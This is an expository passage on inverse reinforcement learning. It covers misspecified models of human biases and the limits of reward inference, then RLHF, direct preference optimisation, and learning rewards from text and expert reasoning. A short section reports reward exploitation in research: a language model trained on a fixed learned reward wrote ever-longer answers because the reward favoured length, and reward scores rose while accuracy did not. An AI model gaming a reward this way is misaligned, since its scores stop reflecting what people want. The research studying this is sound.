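The learned reward closed about half the gap between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The robot turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. This is good evidence that the learned reward captured something about the goal, though it was far from a full substitute for the true reward. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state made ordinary imitation worse on some tasks. On a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted one and 1,811 for the expert.

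The condition on the dynamics can fail in ordinary situations. Suppose a worker always alternates between day and night shifts. Adding c points to every day state and subtracting c/γ from every night state leaves the behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from the record whether the worker enjoys the days or dislikes the nights. Fu and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a chain of links between any two states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. Cao and colleagues point out that this is not always enough, because the agent must also have enough actions with different effects. An agent with only one action behaves the same way whatever its reward.

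Later researchers have reported poor transfer in some settings. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame unstable training rather than the method. They argue that large environments almost always satisfy a condition on the dynamics averaged over the agent's actions, and that this condition is enough to recover the reward. But an environment where every action has the same effect can also satisfy it, and behaviour there carries no information about a state-only reward. Their practical advice may still help, since they report much better transfer when the program learns the reward using only fresh experience from the current policy, then trains the new policy with an algorithm that reuses old experience.

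## Checking the assumed link between preferences and behaviour

Many rewards fit the same behaviour even when the behavioural model is correct. In practice the model is also wrong, because people don't choose exactly as the exponential rule predicts. The rule allows for random error, since it treats each choice as an independent random draw in which mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. If the commuter occasionally misses a turning and ends up on the slow road, the temperature can account for it. But the rule doesn't allow for systematic errors, which push choices in the same direction every time. More data do not remove these errors, and an analyst who relies on the rule will mistake them for preferences.

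### Systematic errors

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model systematic errors as changes to an ideal planner's recursion. A short-sighted planner discounts later rewards too steeply or looks only a few steps ahead. A planner with an illusion of control raises each outcome's probability to some power n and rescales the results to sum to 1, so likely outcomes seem even likelier. If a drawbridge is up one day in ten, a driver with n = 2 plans as if it were up one day in 82.

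Attitudes to risk change how the planner counts rewards. One of Chan and colleagues' formulas replaces a gain of r points with log(1 + r) and a loss of r points with −c log(1 + r), where c sets how much more losses count. With c = 2, in the earlier choice between one certain point and a gamble on winning or losing 4, the loss-averse agent gambles 18% of the time, compared with 27% for an agent who cares only about the average. An analyst who ignores loss aversion fits a weight on points of 1.5 instead of 1, mistaking fear of losing for a stronger desire for points.

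People also fail to notice options. The commuter's ten trips averaged 11.2 minutes, which gave a weight of −0.32 per minute. Suppose the map also contains an 8-minute back road that the commuter has never discovered. Picking at random among all four roads would give an average of 11 minutes. The recorded average is higher, so the fitted weight becomes +0.04, as if the commuter slightly preferred longer trips. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, which found that mistakes about the available options are sometimes catastrophic for inference.

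### A short-sighted diner

Suppose a diner leaves the office hungry. A kiosk two minutes away sells a snack worth 2 points, and a café ten minutes away serves a meal worth 5. The diner chooses by the exponential rule at a temperature of 1, but multiplies each option's value by 0.8 for every minute of delay. The snack therefore counts as 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 points and the meal as 5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.54, and the diner goes to the café on 32% of days.

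An analyst who knows the value of the snack tries to infer the value of the meal, θ, but assumes a discount of 0.99. To match the observed choices, θ must satisfy

0.99¹⁰ × θ − 0.99² × 2 = log(0.322 / 0.678) = −0.74

This gives θ = 1.35, so the analyst concludes that the diner likes the meal less than the snack. If a branch of the café opened next to the kiosk, an assistant that relied on this estimate would still recommend the snack. Watching the diner for longer would only make the analyst more certain of the wrong value.

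The size of the mistake depends on how short-sighted the diner is:

| Diner's true discount per minute | Days at the café | Inferred value of the meal (true value 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 93% | 5.00 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 4.56 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 3.48 |
| 0.90 | 53% | 2.30 |
| 0.80 | 32% | 1.35 |

A diner who looks only five minutes ahead, without discounting, is a more extreme case. The diner never considers the café and ends up there by chance 12% of the time, whether the meal is worth 5 points or 500. An analyst who assumes full foresight and no discounting infers that the meal is worth exactly zero points.

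### When the analyst knows the bias

Chan and colleagues used simulations to measure how much such mistakes matter. They generated 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions each, and simulated planners with eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality. They then applied Bayes' theorem to the behaviour to infer the reward, and used log loss to score the probability given to the true reward.

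When the program wrongly treated a biased planner as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. The diner's case shows how this can happen. Suppose the analyst initially considers meal values of 5 and 1 equally likely, then sees the diner go to the café on three of ten days. With the wrong discount of 0.99, the analyst becomes almost certain of the wrong value, at odds of about 270,000 to 1. The correct discount of 0.8 gives odds of only 1.1 to 1 in favour of the right value, because ten days of this diner's behaviour contain very little information about the meal.

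If the program knew the bias, however, seven of the eight kinds of biased behaviour were, at their best settings, more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In another simulation, a driver merged into traffic under one of four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it behaved much the same under all four, and the program typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, that figure rose to 50%. A short-sighted driver overtook by going off the road if it cared enough about speed and merged normally otherwise, so the program could infer something about the reward from the manoeuvre.

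The analyst may not need to know the bias exactly. In many of the simulations, assuming the right kind of bias was enough, even at the wrong strength. Even confusing steep discounting with a short planning horizon gave better results than assuming noisy rationality. These results may not carry over to real people, who have several biases at once, because each simulated planner had only one.

### Whether small errors stay small

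No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so researchers have asked whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove that it may not when actions are continuous. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

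Hong and colleagues give an example in which a demonstrator chooses a single number between 0 and 1. The reward parameter θ also lies between 0 and 1, and people with a high θ prefer high numbers. Suppose the only recorded choice is 0.95, so the analyst infers a θ near 1. The demonstrator might instead have a θ near 0, along with a peculiar attraction to numbers within a tiny interval around 0.95. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes the demonstrator's overall distribution of choices, but it completely changes what the recorded choice implies about θ. They consider this case unlikely in practice because the quirk has to coincide with the data.

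Their positive result bounds the average error over possible sets of demonstrations:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ̃ is the inferred parameter, θ* the true one, π* the person's policy and π̃ the assumed one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using the assumed policy to predict the person's actions. The bound on the squared error is linear in this divergence, so the divergence must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound on the error itself.

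The result requires a single best-fitting reward and a condition called strong log-concavity, whose strength is measured by c. Roughly, the condition means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make vanilla more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, so the condition can fail even in ordinary cases.

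They also bound the divergence for particular biases. If a person has false beliefs about the dynamics, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in beliefs) / (1 − γ)²

With four actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount of 0.99 and an error of only 0.01 in the believed probabilities, this comes to 800, which is far too large to be a useful guarantee. The evidence that ordinary biases cause limited damage therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

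In three grid worlds, simulated agents underestimated how often they would slip or discounted future rewards too steeply. In the video game Lunar Lander, they misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning to play. In all tests, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the divergence between the policies.

To test this with real people, Hong and colleagues collected games of Lunar Lander from ten players and trained a single "human policy" to imitate all of them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then mixed the human policy with the near-optimal policy in varying proportions and used each mixture as the assumed model. They inferred the location of the landing pad, the only unknown in the reward, more accurately as the share of the human policy increased. The error was bound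 to shrink by the end, because the final mixture is the human policy itself. Its smooth decline before that point is useful evidence, but only for one parameter and one artificial way of improving a model.

### Much larger errors from the same small mistakes

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues set up the problem. The squared distance between two rewards can be large even when they rank all policies identically, as when one is double the other. It can also be tiny even when they rank policies in opposite orders, as with weights of −0.001 and +0.001 per minute. Skalse and Abate add that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues had already acknowledged most of these limits.

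Skalse and Abate instead measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders are 1 apart, and unrelated rewards are typically about 0.5 apart. They show that the exponential rule tolerates an error in the behavioural model exactly when the person acts as the rule would predict for a reward close to the true one. The diner acts as the rule predicts for a meal worth 1.35. If the correct discount for judging the diner's interests is 0.99, that reward ranks the two options in the wrong order, so it is 1 away from the true reward.

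They then prove that any error in the assumed discount, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5 or more, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or by way of B. Take any reward, add 990 points to the step from A to B, and subtract 1,000 points from the step from B to C. With a discount of 0.99, the two changes cancel, because the second comes one step later:

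990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0

An analyst who assumes a discount of 0.99 therefore cannot tell the altered reward from the original. If the agent's true discount is 0.98, the changes add 990 − 980 = 10 points to the route through B, which may be enough to reverse the ranking of the routes. Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect. The extreme drawbridge rewards, for example, cancelled only when the bridge was up exactly one day in ten.

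Another theorem covers small changes in the observed policy itself, whatever their cause. It applies to every behavioural model in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour. A commuter who very slightly dislikes driving and one who very slightly enjoys it choose almost identically, so a tiny change in the observed policy can make an analyst confuse them. Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same large shaping term to both commuters' rewards makes those rewards large without affecting behaviour.

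### Whether the two results conflict

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. In the diner's case, the reward has one unknown number, and an analyst who assumes a discount of 0.99 when the true discount is 0.98 infers 4.56 instead of 5. Hong and colleagues' bound describes small errors like this one. If the analyst also allows a separate reward for every step of the walk, the reward can include large terms that cancel under the assumed discount, and Skalse and Abate's theorem applies.

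They also measure error differently. Mistaking a weight of −0.001 for +0.001 is a negligible error by Hong and colleagues' measure but the worst possible error by Skalse and Abate's. A person so nearly indifferent would lose little from the mistake in absolute terms, but Skalse and Abate's distance bounds the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies, which is also small here.

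Fitting a few weights with clear meanings is closer to Hong and colleagues' setting, while fitting a neural network that can assign any reward to any step is closer to Skalse and Abate's. Even for the network, the negative theorems cover only the worst case. One bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail Skalse and Abate's definition, and the theorems do not show how often a fitting program would choose such a reward. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards to exclude such pairs, but this helps only if the true reward remains in the set.

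### Fitting the temperature

A simpler remedy is to keep the exponential rule but measure how erratic each person is, rather than setting the temperature to 1 as many researchers do. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked people to pursue a reward that the researchers had chosen, estimated the temperature from the results, and then used it to infer other rewards.

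They found that assuming too low a temperature does more damage than assuming too high a one. With a low temperature, the analyst treats every mistake as strong evidence about the person's wishes. Suppose the commuter's true weight is −0.5 per minute, and he or she takes the 14-minute route by mistake. The true weight gives that choice a probability of 9% at a temperature of 1 but only 2% at a temperature of 0.5, so the lower temperature makes that weight look much less plausible. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any temperature.

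This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong temperature is harmless. Their result assumes a complete record of behaviour and a reward that can grow or shrink to compensate, whereas Ghosal and colleagues used five demonstrations at a time and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards.

In simulations, fitting the temperature also helped with some systematic errors. It improved inference about short-sighted agents and agents who attended only to the most intense moments of an experience, but not about optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting temperature for optimists varied from one reward to another, so a value measured on one task did not transfer well. Even where fitting helped, inference using a model of the exact bias often did much better.

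In a test, seven people demonstrated routes through a grid using deliberately slippery controls, and the fitted temperature gave better reward estimates than the default. The method needs a task with a known reward, which is easy to arrange in a game. It would be much less convincing with commuters, who would have to pretend to value time differently so that researchers could measure how carefully they normally choose.

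### Habits

The exponential rule also assumes that the person chooses afresh each time. If an analyst already knows the reward, four days on the 12-minute route do not change the prediction for the fifth, which remains 24%. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential to whole policies instead of single trajectories:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

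where β is the inverse of the temperature. A person follows one policy, and each observed action gives information about which one it is. As a simplified example, suppose every commuter has a usual route, taken on 90% of days, with the other two routes sharing the rest equally. Across commuters, the usual routes follow the original probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. After four days on the 12-minute route, the prediction for the fifth day is about 90%.

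A distribution over policies is hard to compute because a policy specifies a probability for every action in every state. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a random vector as an extra input, so that each vector produces a different policy. They trained it to produce policies that earn high rewards and differ from one another. They then trained a second network to predict a person's next action from their earlier ones.

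They tested the method on records of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In all three kitchens, the ordinary exponential rule predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing, even when the reward was known. The new model did almost as well as one trained to imitate other human players, and it adapted to each player within a game lasting less than three minutes, for example by learning that a player kept repeating the same inefficient move.

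Laidlaw and Dragan probably go too far in arguing that a rule which cannot explain behaviour under a known reward cannot recover an unknown one, because Ghosal and colleagues inferred better rewards with the exponential rule even when it described the agents imperfectly. The Overcooked result is still strong evidence against the rule as a description of people, though Laidlaw and Dragan did not test whether their model infers rewards more accurately. The result also affects how much information an analyst has. If the commuter settled on a route years ago, 1,000 trips may reveal little more about preferences than the original decision did, and a standard error that treats the trips as 1,000 independent choices will be far too small.

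### Learning the bias and the reward together

If a person's biases are unknown, an analyst could try to infer both the biases and the reward from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the analyst cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, even by preferring simple explanations. They divide an explanation into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into a policy. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

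Suppose the diner now always goes to the kiosk. All of these explanations fit:

| What the diner wants | How the diner chooses |
|---|---|
| The meal more than the snack | Discounts steeply |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine, whatever the reward |
| To take exactly the steps they take | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid taking exactly those steps | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
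| To avoid both, and the meal most of all | Discounts steeply and pursues the opposite of what they want |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Adding one instruction, "run the planner on the reward", turns any fitting explanation into a program for the policy, so no fitting explanation can be much shorter than the policy's shortest program. The three explanations in the middle of the table come very close to this minimum, because each consists of the policy plus a few simple instructions. The sensible explanation in the first row also contains information about which actions are mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. The explanation in the last row is about as long as the first, since it only adds two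 minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the three useless explanations in the middle and barely distinguishes a person's wishes from their exact opposite.

Observing the person in more environments need not remove this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity that remains under a correct behavioural model. The consequences could also be serious. If the analyst assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever an assistant does, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour would give it at least half the largest possible regret (the shortfall from the best possible result).

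The part of the argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the part about fit. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. But a language designed to favour the right answer would contain the missing assumption, so using one does little to avoid their conclusion.

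### Adding assumptions and other data

To make progress on the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann call for "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be inferred from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

One option is to allow only a few well-understood biases. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in 2015 and 2016, inferring preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting. Suppose an analyst assumes that the original diner, who goes to the café on 32% of days, has a constant but unknown discount. A meal worth 5 with a discount of 0.8 and a meal worth 1.35 with a discount of 0.99 explain the current choices equally well. If the café moves to one minute away, the diner should go there 94% of the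 time under the first explanation and 35% under the second, so a few weeks of observation would distinguish them. The fixed routine could still explain either result, but the analyst has ruled it out by assumption.

A more flexible option is to learn the planner from data. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. They also cite Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, who learned a person's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics and inferred more accurate rewards. Learning only these beliefs is a narrower problem, because the planner is otherwise rational.

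Tasks with known rewards, like those Ghosal and colleagues used, let an analyst rule out explanations that ordinary observation can't. If a player has agreed to score as many points as possible, the analyst can't explain a poor score by saying that the player wants nothing. The analyst still has to assume that the player adopted the goal and makes the same kinds of mistakes in the rest of life.

Another proposal treats biases as sensible uses of limited thinking time, which would let an analyst derive the planner instead of learning it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice. They also reject the proposal's assumption that human goals roughly match the goals of evolution.

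Recent methods still rely on assumptions like these. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) infers a distribution of possible rewards for each action and compares the full range of returns instead of only the averages. This can distinguish a steady reward from a variable one with the same mean. But the researchers choose the agent's attitude to risk in advance, usually assuming a strong focus on the worst outcomes. If that assumption is wrong, an analyst could again confuse caution with a difference in what the agent wants.

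Checking any of these methods on real people is difficult because nobody knows their true rewards. Chan and colleagues point out that asking people doesn't avoid the problem, because interpreting their answers requires assumptions about how they report their preferences. The experiments with people therefore used games with set goals. Studies of people pursuing their own goals, such as the 2026 study of museum visitors' paths, usually test how well a method predicts behaviour instead. When the café is ten minutes away, such a test cannot distinguish an impatient diner who loves the meal from a patient one who hardly cares for it.

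## Learning from comparisons and from written text

An analyst could remove the delay from the diner's choice by offering a snack and a meal that are both ready now. Developers of language models rely on such comparisons because they can easily show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better.

### Two answers at a time

To fit a reward to text with the trajectory formula, a program would have to sum over every possible text. A comparison has only two options, so its normalising sum has only two terms. If answers y₁ and y₂ have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

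P(y₁ preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule for two options. The better answer wins 73% of comparisons if its reward is 1 point higher, 88% if 2 points higher and 95% if 3 points higher.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually apply the model, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. The language model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. Next, the developers fit a reward model, a neural network that assigns a score to any prompt and answer, so that the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score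 highly.

The two-term sum requires somebody to make the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to compare answers than to write expert ones. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, argue that collecting comparisons is often slow and expensive, while many fields have plenty of expert answers, such as highly rated posts on question-and-answer sites.

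Comparisons also show only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the fitted rewards can't show whether a good answer about cooking is worth more than a good answer about tax. If the judges have systematic biases, the reward model will learn those too.

### Staying close to the starting model

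A reward model is reliable only for answers like those people compared. Developers therefore penalise the language model for moving away from its starting version, π₀. For each prompt x, they look for the policy π that will

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here β is the penalty weight, and the divergence KL is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's answers. Writing r as β log exp(r/β) combines the two terms into one:

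−β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and the quantity to maximise becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

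Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting model prefers the worst of them:

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | 7% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 66% |

A heavy penalty leaves the starting model almost unchanged, and a light one moves most of the probability to the best answer.

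The formula for π* matches the trajectory distribution term by term, if the latter includes the reference distribution that Snoswell and colleagues added:

| Language model | Trajectory distribution |
|---|---|
| Answer y | Trajectory τ |
| Starting model π₀(y \| x) | Reference distribution q(τ) |
| Reward r(x, y) | Score θ · f(τ) |
| Penalty weight β | Temperature |
| Z(x), one for each prompt | Z, one for each origin and destination |

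An analyst uses this formula to infer the reward from behaviour. A developer who already has a reward model uses it to define the target for the new language model. The developer also sets β, so here β doesn't measure how carefully anyone chooses.

### Direct preference optimisation

Since Z(x) covers every possible answer, developers cannot compute π* directly, and reinforcement learning only approaches it by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

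r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [log (π*(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − log (π*(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))]))

In the example with β = 1, answer C rises from 10% to 34%, a log ratio of 1.23, and answer A falls from 60% to 28%, a log ratio of −0.77. The log ratios differ by 2, the gap between the two answers' rewards.

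Direct preference optimisation puts the language model being trained in place of π* and adjusts it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest changes for pairs the model ranks wrongly. The method needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, it controlled the sentiment of text better than the standard reinforcement-learning method and did at least as well on summaries and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making training much simpler and more stable.

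The reward implied by the trained model, β log(π/π₀), is the log-policy reward again, measured relative to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model. The missing β log Z(x) is one unknown number per prompt, which the comparisons could not have determined.

### Words as actions

Most text comes without comparisons, but an analyst can treat it as a demonstration. The state is the text written so far, and the action is the next word (or token, which may be part of a word). The dynamics are deterministic because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same longer text. In an early application, *Mapping Language to Programs using Multiple Reward Components with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a program-writing model by imitation, then alternated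 between estimating a maximum-entropy reward and improving the model with reinforcement learning.

Plain imitation trains a network to predict each next word from the words before it. The network gives every possible next word w a score f(s, w), and the word's probability is

π(w | s) = exp(f(s, w)) / Σ exp(f(s, w′))

This is the causal-entropy policy with f as the action value. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) proves that, because the dynamics are deterministic, this ordinary training is a form of maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. Subtracting the value of the text with a word added from that word's score gives a reward for the word. Inverse reinforcement learning can therefore improve on imitation only if it restricts the reward or lets the model practise on its own text. Practice could help because an imitator is trained only on good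 texts, and after one mistake it has to continue a text unlike any of them.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a restriction. Their method minimises the average, over the demonstrated words, of

−log π(a | s) + λ (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))²

The first term is plain imitation, and it is all that remains when λ is zero. The expression in brackets is the reward implied by the model's probabilities and soft values, so the second term penalises large implied rewards. Imitation alone leaves the soft values undetermined, but the penalty links each state's soft value to that of the next state, so what the model learns about one word depends on what comes after it.

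Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on models with up to 3 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems, summaries and translation. They found small but notable gains in quality over imitation, and larger gains in the variety of the texts. Updates were modestly slower, taking 196 milliseconds instead of 189 for the smallest model they timed and 1,355 instead of 1,031 for the largest. Letting the model practise on its own text more than doubled these times and increased variety, but hardly improved accuracy on the mathematics problems. Their explanation is that a language model cannot take back a word, so practice can't teach it to undo a mistake.

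They also checked whether the learned reward was higher for better texts, using a version trained partly on the model's own text. The rank correlation between the reward and a standard quality score was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for mathematics. For plain imitation, the correlation was close to zero in all three tasks. The scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a reference text, so those two correlations mainly show that the reward is higher for texts similar to the demonstrations. The mathematics score depends only on the final number, and the reward was a much weaker guide to it.

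### Learning to reason from expert answers

Recent work applies these ideas to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Expert demonstrations often include only the answer, and computing an answer's probability would mean summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Cai and colleagues avoid this sum by assuming that the answers follow the penalised-reward policy. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

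(1/β) × (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the model's answers)

This is the usual gradient for a neural-network reward.

The reward comes from a critic, which compares an expert's answer with the model's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns reward when the critic picks the wrong answer, and a smaller reward for a tie. One network plays both roles and trains on both by reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks, and for poetry the share of comparisons with an expert's poem that the model won:

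| Task and model size | Imitation | Best other method without a checker | Critic | Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

In the number game, the critic-trained model learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack. Its accuracy rose to 61.3% when it could write twice as much reasoning, while the imitator stayed at 40.7%. The poetry result is less certain because the only judge was another language model, GPT-5.

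Showing the critic two answers at once also helped. When the critic judged single answers instead, the smallest model's accuracy in general mathematics fell from 41.3% to 36.9%. As the model's answers approach the expert's, a critic that sees only one answer does no better than chance, like the discriminator that outputs ½ for every route.

These results show that the critic works well for training, but they don't show how useful its reward is on its own. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested a learned reward in several roles. They trained a classifier to separate good reasoning from bad. The good examples were the expert's reasoning and any attempt by the model that reached the expert's final answer. The bad examples were attempts that reached a different answer and expert reasoning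 to which the researchers had added errors. The classifier gave a reward at the end of the reasoning, every 15 tokens or at every token.

Training on the best of these three rewards beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The comparison somewhat favours the method, since it had three tries in each case and imitation had one. The result also may not carry over to open-ended writing, because where a question has one right answer, checking for agreement with the expert is nearly the same as checking the answer automatically.

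The reward was also useful without further training. When a model made 16 attempts at each question, choosing the one with the highest reward beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 tests. To test whether the reward could locate mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into correct reasoning. For the best model, the sharpest drop in reward came within seven tokens of the error 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance.

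### Optimising a learned reward

Choosing among 16 attempts is a weak test of a reward, because the reward has no influence on how the model produces them. Reinforcement learning changes the model to raise the score, so it can expose flaws in the reward that the original attempts did not. In one of Fanconi and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, a model trained on the end-of-reasoning reward got 85.8% of problems right. The same model got 38.4% when trained on the token-by-token reward, compared with 70.1% for imitation. Fanconi and colleagues also warn that the learned reward can keep rising during training while accuracy does not.

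*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows one such failure in detail. Although the title refers to humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, which were 4,000 answers aimed at either adults or children. The reward used only eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the demonstrations from answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, and the reward was the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer was a demonstration.

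The researchers started from a model already trained to imitate the demonstrations, then optimised the reward in two ways. In one run they kept the reward fixed, and in the other they kept refitting it to the model's latest answers. A separate language model compared the results with answers from the original model, before any of this training:

| Training | Average length in tokens | Wins against the original model |
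|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 79.0% |
| Imitation, then fixed reward | 1,480 | 58.1% |
| Imitation, then refitted reward | 648 | 85.8% |

The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, but the fixed reward tended to rise with length, so the model wrote longer and longer answers. By the end, the reward ranked a demonstration above one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time. Because the features had names, the researchers could trace the problem to the weights on length. When they removed length from the features, the fixed reward gave 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%, so refitting mattered mainly when the reward contained something the model could exploit.

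The method did not always beat simpler ones. With Gemma, a different model family, it won 61.8% of comparisons, while using the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings directly as the reward won 75.9%. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also have favoured certain styles or lengths.

A refitted reward captures how the demonstrations differ from the model's current answers, so it changes as the model does. After training, it barely distinguished the demonstrations from the model's answers. It is therefore useful for improving that model, but it is a poor record of what the demonstrator wanted. The fixed reward could serve as such a record, but it failed as soon as a model optimised it hard. The pouring cost from guided cost learning had a similar weakness when researchers used it to train a new controller.

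### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

Researchers can also treat a trained language model as the demonstrator and try to infer what its training rewarded. They can test the method by training a model on a known reward and then trying to recover that reward, which they can't do with people.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, recovered rewards from two small language models trained to avoid toxic language, using a maximum-margin method instead of maximum entropy. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. However, the method used pairs that contrasted non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original, so the choice of data had already singled out toxicity as the target.

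They then used the recovered rewards to retrain the models. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic output was 12.4% before any toxicity training, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. Training on a reward recovered from a badly trained version of the model raised the probability to 16.5%. For the larger model, the true reward had only reduced the probability from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the 22.3% achieved with the recovered reward is weak evidence. Many rewards also fitted about equally well, with some penalising toxic sentences heavily and others mainly rewarding harmless ones.

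Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from the maximum-entropy formula. They assume that the trained model is the penalised-reward policy for some unknown reward R, with the model before training as π₀. For each prompt, they mix one answer from the trained model with four from the earlier one, and fit R to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability that answer i is the right one is proportional to

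π(yᵢ | x) / π₀(yᵢ | x) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)/β) / Z(x)

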